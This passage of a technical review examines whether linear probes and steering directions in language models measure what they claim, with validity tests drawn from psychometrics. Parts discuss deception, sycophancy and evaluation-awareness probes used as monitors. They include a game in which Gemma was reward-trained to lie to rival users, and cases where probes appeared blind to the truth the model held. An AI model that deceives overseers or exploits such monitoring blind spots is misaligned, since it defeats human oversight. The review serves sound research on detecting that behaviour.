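Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries. Among examples with the same label, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The concept adds 10 to the first entry and 2 to the second, so the difference in means is Δμ = (10, 2). The discriminant divides each entry of Δμ by its variance, which gives (10/100, 2/1) = (0.1, 2). The second entry separates the labels better, even though it changes less, because it changes by two standard deviations instead of one. The discriminant and the difference in means are 76 degrees apart. If the entries are normally distributed, the discriminant has an AUROC of 0.94 and the difference in means only 0.77.

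Sadeghi and Becker explain this gap with a distinction that Haufe and colleagues drew in 2014 for recordings of brain activity. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from a measurement, and a pattern describes how the measurement changes when the signal does. The discriminant is a filter and the difference in means is a pattern. Multiplying a filter by the covariance turns it back into a pattern. In the example, multiplying the discriminant (0.1, 2) by the variances 100 and 1 gives (10, 2), the difference in means.

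So the cosine between one concept's probe and another's difference in means is hard to interpret, since the two methods would give a cosine well below 1 even for a single concept. Using the same estimator for both concepts doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a second concept adds 10 to the first entry and subtracts 2 from the second, in examples with the same spread. The two differences in means, (10, 2) and (10, −2), have a cosine of 0.92. The two discriminants, (0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2), have a cosine of −0.995. Depending on the estimator, a researcher could report that the concepts nearly coincide or are nearly opposite.

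Real probes usually fall somewhere in between. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to every variance before inverting. This is a form of regularization:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A very large λ outweighs the covariance, so the probe points in almost the same direction as the difference in means. In the example, setting λ to the average variance, 50.5, reduces the angle between the two from 76 degrees to 19. The cosine therefore depends on a setting that researchers normally choose to improve classification.

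### Reading and steering favour different directions

Sadeghi and Becker used this formula to build the range of directions they compared for reading and steering. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA and reviews from Yelp. For each model and concept, they estimated the averages and the covariance from about half of the data. They then computed 13 directions with λ between 0.001 and 1,000 times the average variance, and added the difference in means as the end point.

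Pushes of the same length aren't a fair comparison for steering, since one direction may disturb the model's other behaviour more than another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore gave every direction the same side-effect budget. They ran each model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, with and without steering, and measured the average change in its predictions for the next token:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over the neutral sentences

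Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The budget was the value of K from steering along the difference in means at one fixed, modest strength. Sadeghi and Becker steered along each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at that budget. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and the effect on sentiment as the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

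In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading had a λ of one to three times the average variance. The best direction for steering had a λ of 10 to 316 times the average variance or, in some cases, was hard to tell apart from the difference in means. Directions near the reading optimum had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the difference in means. Two useful directions for one concept in one model can therefore be 63–76 degrees apart, even though they come from the same examples.

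A simple model explains most of this. It assumes that a push changes the behaviour only through its component along the difference in means, so a direction's effect is proportional to its cosine with the difference in means multiplied by the strength that the budget allows. The reading directions disturbed neutral text less, which allowed pushes 1.3–1.5 times as strong, but this didn't make up for their low cosines. The model correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, but it was less accurate about the size of the effects. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the best directions steered better than it predicted, so other components must also have contributed.

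Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59, the range of near-best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means than the range of near-best reading directions did, though the two ranges partly overlapped in four of these. The remaining combination was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference in means didn't steer at all. The result also held in all six main combinations when the texts for reading and steering matched. It held when they steered by rotating the hidden state instead of adding to it, in the four main combinations where rotation could use up the same budget.

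Several limits apply:

- For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27–56% better than the difference in means. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The gap between reading and steering is thus more robust than the exact location of the best steering direction.
- The budget covers only the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could disturb other tasks by different amounts.
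- The truthfulness result rests on a single dataset and on a shift in likelihoods, which may not change the answer the model gives.
- The family comes from a formula, and trained logistic-regression probes may behave differently.

Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference in means was better at steering, consistent with Sadeghi and Becker. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data. The choice of estimator can therefore affect how well a direction detects or steers, but neither estimator always steers better.

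In Gemma, two directions with a cosine near zero can track the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of different models and used them to carry the sentiment difference-in-means vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The imported vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference in means, yet produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's difference in means separates positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of only 0.63, so most of its length probably lies in components that have little to do with sentiment and that dominate the cosine but contribute little to steering.

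### The cosine depends on the coordinates

A model could store the same information in other coordinates. Suppose we multiply every hidden state h by an invertible matrix A. Nothing is lost, because multiplying by the inverse of A recovers h. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out how directions have to change in response. A difference in means is a displacement between hidden states, so it becomes Av. A probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, because only then does it give every example the same score as before:

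(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh

This difference matters when probes are transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes from Llama and Qwen to Gemma. These probes achieved 86–91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the rule for probes, but at most 17% under the rule for displacements.

Cosines stay the same only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. We can apply a different kind of change to the earlier two-concept example by dividing the first entry of every hidden state by 10. Both entries then have a standard deviation of 1 among examples with the same label.

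| Coordinates | Estimator | First concept | Second concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difference in means | (10, 2) | (10, −2) | 0.92 |
| Original | Discriminant | (0.1, 2) | (0.1, −2) | −0.995 |
| First entry divided by 10 | Either | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.60 |

Whitening makes the variation equal in all directions. This removes the difference between filter and pattern, so both estimators now agree. The cosine of −0.60 is the correlation between the two discriminants' readings among examples with the same label.

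Whether such a change of coordinates is a serious objection depends on where in the model the directions come from. Inside an attention block, the model compares tokens by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. Two sets of weights can therefore compute exactly the same function but give different cosines between queries, so those cosines aren't properties of the function.

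The objection is weaker for the hidden states that most studies use, because this exchange between queries and keys doesn't affect them. Models such as Llama also rescale each hidden state according to its ordinary length before every block. Rotating the coordinates preserves that length, and the weights can absorb the rotation, but a general A would change the length. Ordinary angles between hidden states therefore have some basis in how the model works, but that doesn't mean perpendicular directions represent independent concepts.

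### The causal inner product

At the output, the coordinates are again largely arbitrary. A model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with the final hidden state, then converts the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these probabilities don't change if we multiply all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and the final hidden states by A⁻ᵀ. We therefore can't determine from the model's predictions which angles between unembedding vectors are the right ones.

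Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the angles according to what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change freely while the other stays fixed. The language of a word and its gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park, Choe and Veitch look for an inner product, a generalized dot product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Their estimate of this causal inner product is:

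⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening these vectors and then taking an ordinary dot product. If A changes the coordinates, it changes u, v and the covariance together, and the effects cancel, so the causal inner product doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates at the output. It also aligns the direction that measures a concept with the direction that changes it, much as whitening did in the example.

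The method requires someone to decide which concepts are causally separable. To derive the covariance formula from separability, it also assumes that the readings for separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, with rare tokens counting as much as common ones. Honesty and confidence may be separable in principle but still be correlated in a model's training text.

The formula also applies to unembedding vectors, whereas most directions for honesty or refusal come from middle layers. A researcher could whiten those directions with the covariance of the hidden states at the same layer, but the result would depend on which texts were used to compute the hidden states.

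Evidence on whether whitening helps is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained networks to break unembedding vectors down into learned features. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested a method that uses whitening to align concept vectors between languages, and found no benefit on the paper's measure across 17 models and four language pairs.

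Some researchers infer separability from the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it for every pair in a set of concepts and interprets values near zero as approximate separability. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of work by Park, Choe, Veitch and colleagues, argues that the perpendicular directions reported there appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

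We would expect this from the geometry of random vectors. After whitening, the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, so the participation ratio equals the full number of dimensions and unrelated directions are again almost always nearly perpendicular. Whitening can also amplify sampling error, because it magnifies the directions with the least variance. Researchers who whiten therefore need to recompute the reliabilities afterwards. They also need to check pairs of concepts that clearly aren't separable, such as a change from English to French and a change from English to Russian. If the cosines for those pairs are also near zero, a cosine near zero between honesty and confidence is not evidence that the two are separable.

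## Does each probe respond to its own construct and not to the other?

Researchers build honesty and confidence probes to score texts, so the scores are a more direct test than the angle between the probes. An honesty probe's scores should correlate with other measures of honesty, which psychologists call convergent validity, and should not correlate with confidence, which they call discriminant validity.

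### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to test both requirements together. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To separate these explanations, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods. The correlations between all the scores form the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

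One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated each other on honesty, courtesy and other traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits.

| Comparison | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Honesty ratings (reliability) | 0.80 |
| Same trait, different methods | Honesty rating and honesty test | 0.12 |
| Different traits, same method | Honesty rating and courtesy rating | 0.74 |
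| Different traits, different methods | Honesty rating and courtesy test | 0.14 |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
- They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods.
- They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should show a similar pattern of correlations with each other under every method.

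Honesty fails the second and third criteria here, and noise isn't the main reason. The honesty test had a reliability of only 0.38, but correcting for noise raises the correlation between the two honesty measures from 0.12 to just 0.22. The same correction raises the correlation between rated honesty and rated courtesy from 0.74 to 0.91. The children apparently gave high ratings on every trait to classmates they liked. Campbell and Fiske call this effect of the measurement method on scores "method variance". They detect it by checking whether two traits correlate more strongly when one method measures both.

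Most of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske examined failed the third criterion. *EviDial* (2026) reports a matrix that meets it on average, for yes-or-no judgements of whether nine depression symptoms could be assessed under five protocols. Judgements of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738, compared with 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average changed these figures to 0.620 and −0.069, so the correlation between different symptoms came mostly from participants whose results were high or low overall. Probe scores could have a similar problem if, for example, long texts score highly on every probe.

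### From questionnaires to probes

For probes, the traits are constructs such as honesty and confidence, and texts take the place of the schoolchildren. The methods are the researcher's datasets, prompt formats and estimators. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar matrix for language model outputs, in which the methods are direct questions, paraphrases and questions in another language.

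A researcher can fill the matrix with cosines, correlations between scores, or cross-AUROCs. A cross-AUROC measures how well a probe for one construct predicts the labels of another. The ideal value for two unrelated constructs is 0.5. A value of 0.2 is as bad as 0.8, because a probe that ranks the texts backwards still responds to the wrong construct.

Correlations between scores on varied text are more informative than cosines because they reflect how the hidden states vary and don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Unlike cosines, they can also compare an honesty probe with a measure that isn't a direction, such as human ratings of honesty.

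The correlation between two probes' scores depends on the texts used. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when a sample varies little in one of the traits, so a set of uniformly honest answers would make almost any honesty probe look unrelated to other probes. If all the texts come from one dataset, two probes may also correlate because both respond to some peculiarity of that dataset.

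*Don't Ask* (2026) compares two very different methods, probes and a model's own numerical ratings of states such as wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Correlations between pairs of probes ranged from −0.85 to 0.79, with a median absolute value of 0.15. In four of six pairs of states, the ratings correlated more strongly than the probes did, or with the opposite sign, so the correlation between the probes couldn't explain the correlation between the ratings. These results fail the fourth criterion. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe a simple index for this criterion. It is the correlation between two lists, each containing the correlations between traits under one method.

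Cosines can still be useful if the matrix contains several constructs and several datasets. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that process both images and text. They made two sets of simulated street scenes for each of four visual concepts (presence, count, position and orientation). For presence, one set used a pedestrian and the other a traffic barrel. Probes for the same concept were generally more similar to each other than to probes for other concepts, as the third criterion requires. The result was weakest for orientation, where the cosine between same-concept probes was at most 0.20 and the probes worked poorly.

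However, Theodoridis and colleagues took these cosines at the point where the model chooses its answer. Both presence questions had "yes" or "no" answers, and both counting questions had number words, so some of the agreement may come from the answer words rather than the visual concepts.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes a cosine table that shows how much a dataset can matter. The paper builds difference-in-means directions for eleven kinds of refusal. One direction came from harmful requests in the WildGuard dataset, four from categories of unsafe request in SorryBench, and one from XSTest, a test of excessive caution. The other five came from CoCoNot, which contains harmful requests as well as requests that a model should decline or question for other reasons, including "indeterminate" requests,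 which have no definite answer.

Each direction was normally computed from 32 prompts that the model should not simply comply with and 32 benign ones. Joad and colleagues repeated the sampling and found that directions for the same category had an average cosine of 0.975–0.990. Two SorryBench categories have only 50 prompts each, so any two samples of 32 must overlap, which makes their directions look more stable than they are. The CoCoNot and WildGuard categories are much larger, and sampling error can't explain cosines of 0.6 or 0.7 between their directions.

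The CoCoNot safety direction compares with the others as follows:

| Compared with | Construct | Dataset | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard safety | Same | Different | 0.663 |
| Four SorryBench categories | Similar | Different | 0.811–0.885 |
| CoCoNot indeterminate requests | Different | Same | 0.719 |
| Three other CoCoNot categories | Different | Same | 0.550–0.692 |

The two safety directions are less similar (0.663) than the CoCoNot directions for safety and indeterminate requests (0.719). In this comparison, directions from the same dataset are more similar than directions for the same construct, so the third criterion fails. The result isn't general, because the CoCoNot safety direction is closer to every SorryBench direction than to any other CoCoNot direction.

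The choice of benign prompts probably explains much of this. CoCoNot and SorryBench contain no matching benign prompts, so Joad and colleagues borrowed them from WildGuard. All five CoCoNot directions therefore include any other differences between the two datasets, such as length or phrasing. The WildGuard direction doesn't, because both of its averages come from WildGuard.

The rest of the table fits this explanation. The four CoCoNot directions that don't concern safety have an average cosine of 0.64 with CoCoNot safety but only 0.24 with WildGuard safety. Campbell and Fiske would take this gap as a sign of method variance. The construct matters too, since the two safety directions have a cosine of 0.663, far above 0.24, which satisfies the second criterion.

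The high cosines between CoCoNot safety and SorryBench are also hard to interpret. Both sets of directions are computed by subtracting the same baseline, WildGuard's benign prompts, so they would share a component if CoCoNot and SorryBench prompts differed from WildGuard's in similar ways. A fairer comparison would use benign prompts in each dataset's style, and also indeterminate requests in WildGuard's style, because only CoCoNot covers both constructs. Without that comparison, the table doesn't establish that the model has eleven separate kinds of refusal, especially since steering along any of the directions raises refusal in much the same way.

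### How much depends on the system prompt

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much several design choices affect deception probes. They gave a model the same factual statement after an honest or a deceptive system prompt, which is the instruction that precedes a conversation. They then trained logistic regression to tell from the hidden states which prompt the model had received. In all they trained 2,000 probes with different pairs of prompts, sets of statements, layers and choices of tokens, and tested them on examples from three deception datasets. An analysis of variance divided the variation in AUROC among these choices:

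| Design choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

If we treat all the probes as measures of deception, the 70.6% is method variance. Two researchers could use the same statements, layer and estimator and still get very different deception probes because they worded their instructions differently. A low cosine between an honesty direction and a confidence direction might also come from the prompts used to build them.

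But some of the 70.6% may reflect differences between constructs. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of prompts that varied only the wording of the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and another 16 for specific types of deception, such as white lies, forgery and concealment. If these types are different constructs, changing the prompt changes the trait as well as the method. They favour a similar interpretation, that the probes detect the intent to deceive, which changes with the prompt but not with the statement. Running the analysis on the 34 rewordings alone would give a cleaner estimate of method variance.

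The small share for training data also has a narrow meaning, because the training sets differed mainly in the kind of factual statement they contained. A greater change of format might have mattered much more, as it did for the deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Four of their five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the AI Liar test, but the best reached only 0.706 on the Roleplaying test, so convergent validity was poor. The honest and deceptive examples in AI Liar, like those in the training data, contain the same answer and differ only in the system prompt, whereas those in Roleplaying share a scenario and differ in the answer. A similar probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had earlier reached 0.964 on Roleplaying.

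To test discriminant validity, Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and ran every probe on every dataset. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance. On several datasets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many other probes also did well. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intention to deceive.

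The score correlations support this. Six of the probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, correlated with each other at 0.84–0.97. Their shared training statements, layer and estimator could explain these correlations. But Natarajan and colleagues used the same method to train seven probes for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-play and admitting ignorance, and those seven formed their own cluster. The method alone would not have separated them from the deception probes.

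### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning something that has little to do with the construct. Hewitt and Liang addressed this for probes of grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019). Their control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the probe could have memorized the real labels too.

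A linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries can almost always fit 64 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the probe tracks its construct. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, unless they reuse the training scenarios. A researcher could check for this problem by giving each scenario a random label that all its examples share. If a probe trained on these labels can predict them for new examples, it recognizes the scenarios. The researcher should then test the honesty probe on scenarios absent from its training data.

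Later work has added other controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes to distinguish prompts that test a model from prompts in ordinary use. To check whether an arbitrary direction would do as well, it compared them with random probes whose entries came from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe. It also compared them with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, to check whether such surface features were enough.

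None of these controls tests whether the probe is responding to a different construct. If the honest answers in a dataset are usually confident, a probe that responds only to confidence will still do better than a probe trained on random labels, a random direction or prompt length. To rule this out, a researcher needs texts in which honesty and confidence vary independently.

### Crossing the two properties

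A crossed design has equal numbers of texts for every combination of the two properties. For honesty and confidence, the combinations are honest and confident, honest and hesitant, dishonest and confident, and dishonest and hesitant. Knowing whether a text is honest then gives no information about whether it is confident.

Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and the following averages:

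| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1 |
| Dishonest | 1 | 0 |

This probe responds equally to honesty and confidence. A second probe responds only to honesty, with an average of 2 for both honest groups and 0 for both dishonest ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROCs are:

| Test | Mixed probe | Honesty-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and confident against dishonest and hesitant | 0.92 | 0.92 |
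| Honest against dishonest, at equal confidence | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Confident against hesitant, at equal honesty | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The first test can't tell the probes apart because its two labels coincide completely. The crossed tests show the difference immediately.

With a probe for each construct, a researcher should report four numbers:

- how well the honesty probe predicts honesty
- how well the honesty probe predicts confidence
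- how well the confidence probe predicts confidence
- how well the confidence probe predicts honesty

Each probe should have a high AUROC for its own construct and an AUROC close to 0.5 for the other. Each value should be an average of AUROCs computed with the other construct held fixed. Publishing the separate AUROCs is also useful, because opposite errors can cancel in the average. For example, a probe that scores confident texts higher among honest answers and lower among dishonest ones could average 0.5 for confidence.

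An AUROC near 0.5 is convincing only with enough texts. When two groups of n texts each have the same distribution of scores, the standard error of the AUROC is about 1/√(6n). With 50 texts per group, values from 0.39 to 0.61 are consistent with no effect. Narrowing that range to 0.45–0.55 takes about 250 texts per group.

Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data shows why the combinations matter. In a sycophantic example, the assistant agrees with a user's false claim. The other examples are candid, but in 29% of them the assistant agrees because the user is right. A probe that detected only agreement would score a sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and the same as the 29% that agree. Its AUROC would be about 0.86 (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5). Their best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples of the same kind and 0.879 on examples about arithmetic.

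They didn't test whether their probes could separate sycophantic from honest agreement, and they list this as a limitation. But if the test sets contain the same mix, we can calculate a minimum AUROC for that separation. The overall AUROC is 0.71a + 0.29b, where a is the AUROC for sycophantic agreement against disagreement and b is the AUROC for sycophantic against honest agreement. Since a can't exceed 1, b must be at least 0.92 on the first set. On arithmetic, the minimum is only 0.58, so the probe could have relied almost entirely on detecting agreement.

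Joad and colleagues used a crossed design for refusal. Their test set has 50 prompts in each of four categories: harmful prompts that the model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, benign prompts that it refused and benign prompts that it answered. They used larger pools of prompts from the same categories to build one direction that separates refused from answered harmful prompts, and another that does the same for benign prompts. If refusal were a single direction, these two should be similar, but their cosine averaged only 0.28. Noise can't explain most of the gap, because repeated estimates of the same direction agreed at 0.86 for harmful prompts and 0.77 for benign ones.

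Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two measures of a trait disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. All three are possible here. The model may refuse harmful and benign requests through different processes, or one of the directions may reflect differences in topic or wording between the refused and answered prompts.

### What the matrix leaves open

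Two distinct constructs may be correlated. If people tend to sound more confident when they tell the truth, even perfect probes for honesty and confidence will have correlated scores on ordinary text. Campbell and Fiske found this problem in a study of trainee psychologists with assertiveness and talkativeness, which most psychologists would consider distinct traits. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.48 with how talkative their teammates rated them, slightly higher than the correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings for either trait (0.46 and 0.43).

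A crossed design removes the correlation, but some combinations may be rare or artificial. The labelled XSTest examples that Joad and colleagues used included 161 refusals of harmful prompts and only 32 of benign ones. A probe that works on balanced examples may also behave differently on ordinary text, so it makes sense to report results for both.

The matrix also covers only the constructs that the researcher includes. Campbell and Fiske point out that no one can show that a trait differs from all other traits. An honesty probe that doesn't respond to confidence may still respond to role-play or to the topic of deception. It is also not always clear whether something is a construct or a method. A researcher who studies deception treats role-play as a prompt format, while one who studies role-play treats it as a construct. Marsh and colleagues therefore analyse traits and methods in the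 same way. They also add corrections for measurement error and significance tests, which the original criteria lack.

A significance test doesn't determine how much overlap is acceptable. With enough texts, a cross-AUROC of 0.52 will differ significantly from 0.5 but may not matter in practice. Researchers should set an acceptable limit before they see the results, based on what the probe is for.

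A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging texts, which the AUROC doesn't provide. Suppose a dishonesty probe's scores on confident and hesitant honest answers are both normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for confident answers and 2 for hesitant ones. The AUROC between the two groups is then 0.5, so the matrix shows no effect of confidence. But a monitor that flags every score above 2 would wrongly flag about 2% of the confident answers and 16% of the hesitant ones.

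## Is an honesty probe reading honesty?

A crossed design can show that an honesty probe doesn't respond to confidence. To show that it responds to honesty, a researcher first has to define honesty, because the word covers several properties that usually occur together.

### Five properties called honesty

Depending on the study, an "honest" example may be a true statement, a statement the model believes, the answer the task calls for, a reply with no intention to mislead, or a reply to a prompt that doesn't ask for deception. These properties come apart in quite ordinary cases:

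| Reply | True | Believed | Called for | Meant to mislead | Deception requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wrong answer in a game of "wrong answers only" | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lie that the prompt asked for | No | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Lie to cover up sabotage | No | No | No | Yes | No |

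Suppose a training set contains only correct answers and requested lies. Truth, belief and the request for deception always change together, so adding more data of the same kind won't show which of them a probe tracks. This problem, where candidate labels agree on every training example, is called aliasing.

Many real training sets have this problem, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. One popular method puts the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the label always matches the instruction. Another asks the model to state a fact and fills in either a true or a false reply, so the true reply is also the one that does what the user asked.

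Belief is the hardest of the five properties to label. Researchers usually take their labels from a reference source, but a model may not believe what the source says. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of the statement that Bissau is in Congo, which is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no belief about it. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times in the model's ordinary assistant role and kept only the questions it consistently answered correctly. They call such an answer the model's default belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: clear support earlier in the conversation, the answer the model gives once they remove any pressure to say otherwise, or success in training that required it to learn the statement.

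### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game that separates the truth from the answer the task calls for. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then asks for the bit, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

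| User | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the last two columns are identical, so training a probe to predict the secret bit produces the same probe as training one to predict the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two columns are opposites, so a probe that tracks the bit ranks these trials correctly, while one that tracks the answer ranks them backwards.

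It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials sum to one. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. The AUROC for the secret bit, counting ties as one half, is:

A_truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

For the required answer, the trials where the bit is 0 are the positive examples, so the two scores change places:

A_answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁)

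Either the first score is higher, the second is higher, or they are equal, so the three probabilities sum to 1 and A_truth + A_answer = 1. This holds for any scores, so it isn't a finding about the model. "The truth probe scored 0.006" and "the answer probe scored 0.994" therefore describe the same result.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game. The reward was +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for lying to a rival, with penalties of −1 and −2 for doing the reverse. The trained model lied on every rival trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. Jayabahu then trained logistic-regression probes on the final layer's hidden state, just before the model gave its answer:

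| Training trials | AUROC for the secret bit on new rival trials |
|---|---|
| Ally only (about 350) | 0.006 ± 0.005 |
| Ally and rival (700) | 1.000 |

The figures are averages over three separately trained models, with the standard deviation across the models. The mixed probe could still read the secret bit. With only the ally-trained probe, a researcher might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

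The mixed probe had about twice as many examples, half of them rival trials with the correct labels, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. But adding only ally trials couldn't have shown which label the probe tracked, because the two labels agree on those trials.

In four of the reward-trained models, the ally-only and mixed directions had a cosine of 0.53–0.59 at the final layer, more than 30 standard deviations above the zero expected for random vectors. Yet one direction ranked rival trials perfectly and the other ranked them almost perfectly backwards. The mixed probe isn't just the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, because that would give a cosine of −1.

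The mixed probe also can't be computing the bit from the required answer and the user's role. It would have to count an answer of 1 as evidence for a bit of 1 when the user is an ally and against it when the user is a rival. A linear probe with only those two inputs couldn't do this, so the mixed probe must be using something else in the hidden state.

Aliasing doesn't determine which construct a probe will track. In the models whose ally-only probes failed at the final layer, probes trained the same way at some earlier layers ranked rival trials perfectly. The final layer comes just before the output, which may be why the required answer dominates there. The model's training also matters. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B with two settings. Under one, the model lied on every rival trial and the ally-only probe scored 0.056. Under the other, the model gave rivals the same value whatever the bit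 was, and the probe scored 0.815. The mixed probe scored 1.000 under both.

The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. In a second version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. When Jayabahu instructed a Gemma model to deceive in this version, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, no model learned to deceive reliably about an inferred bit, so the most striking result comes from one game with one-letter answers and a stated bit. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures of deception probes in other papers.

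### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher comparing several prompts or models can train a new probe for each one (refitting) or apply a single probe to all of them (freezing). Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on one wording and used the other 14 for testing. All the probes were trained only on ally trials.

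On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.080–1.000, while the frozen probe scored 0.875–1.000. For one wording, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The model and its hidden states were identical in this comparison, so the whole difference came from the probe, and tests on honest examples did not reveal it. The refitted scores alone might therefore wrongly suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

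This fits the earlier finding that the choice of system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation between deception probes. A fall in a refitted probe's AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

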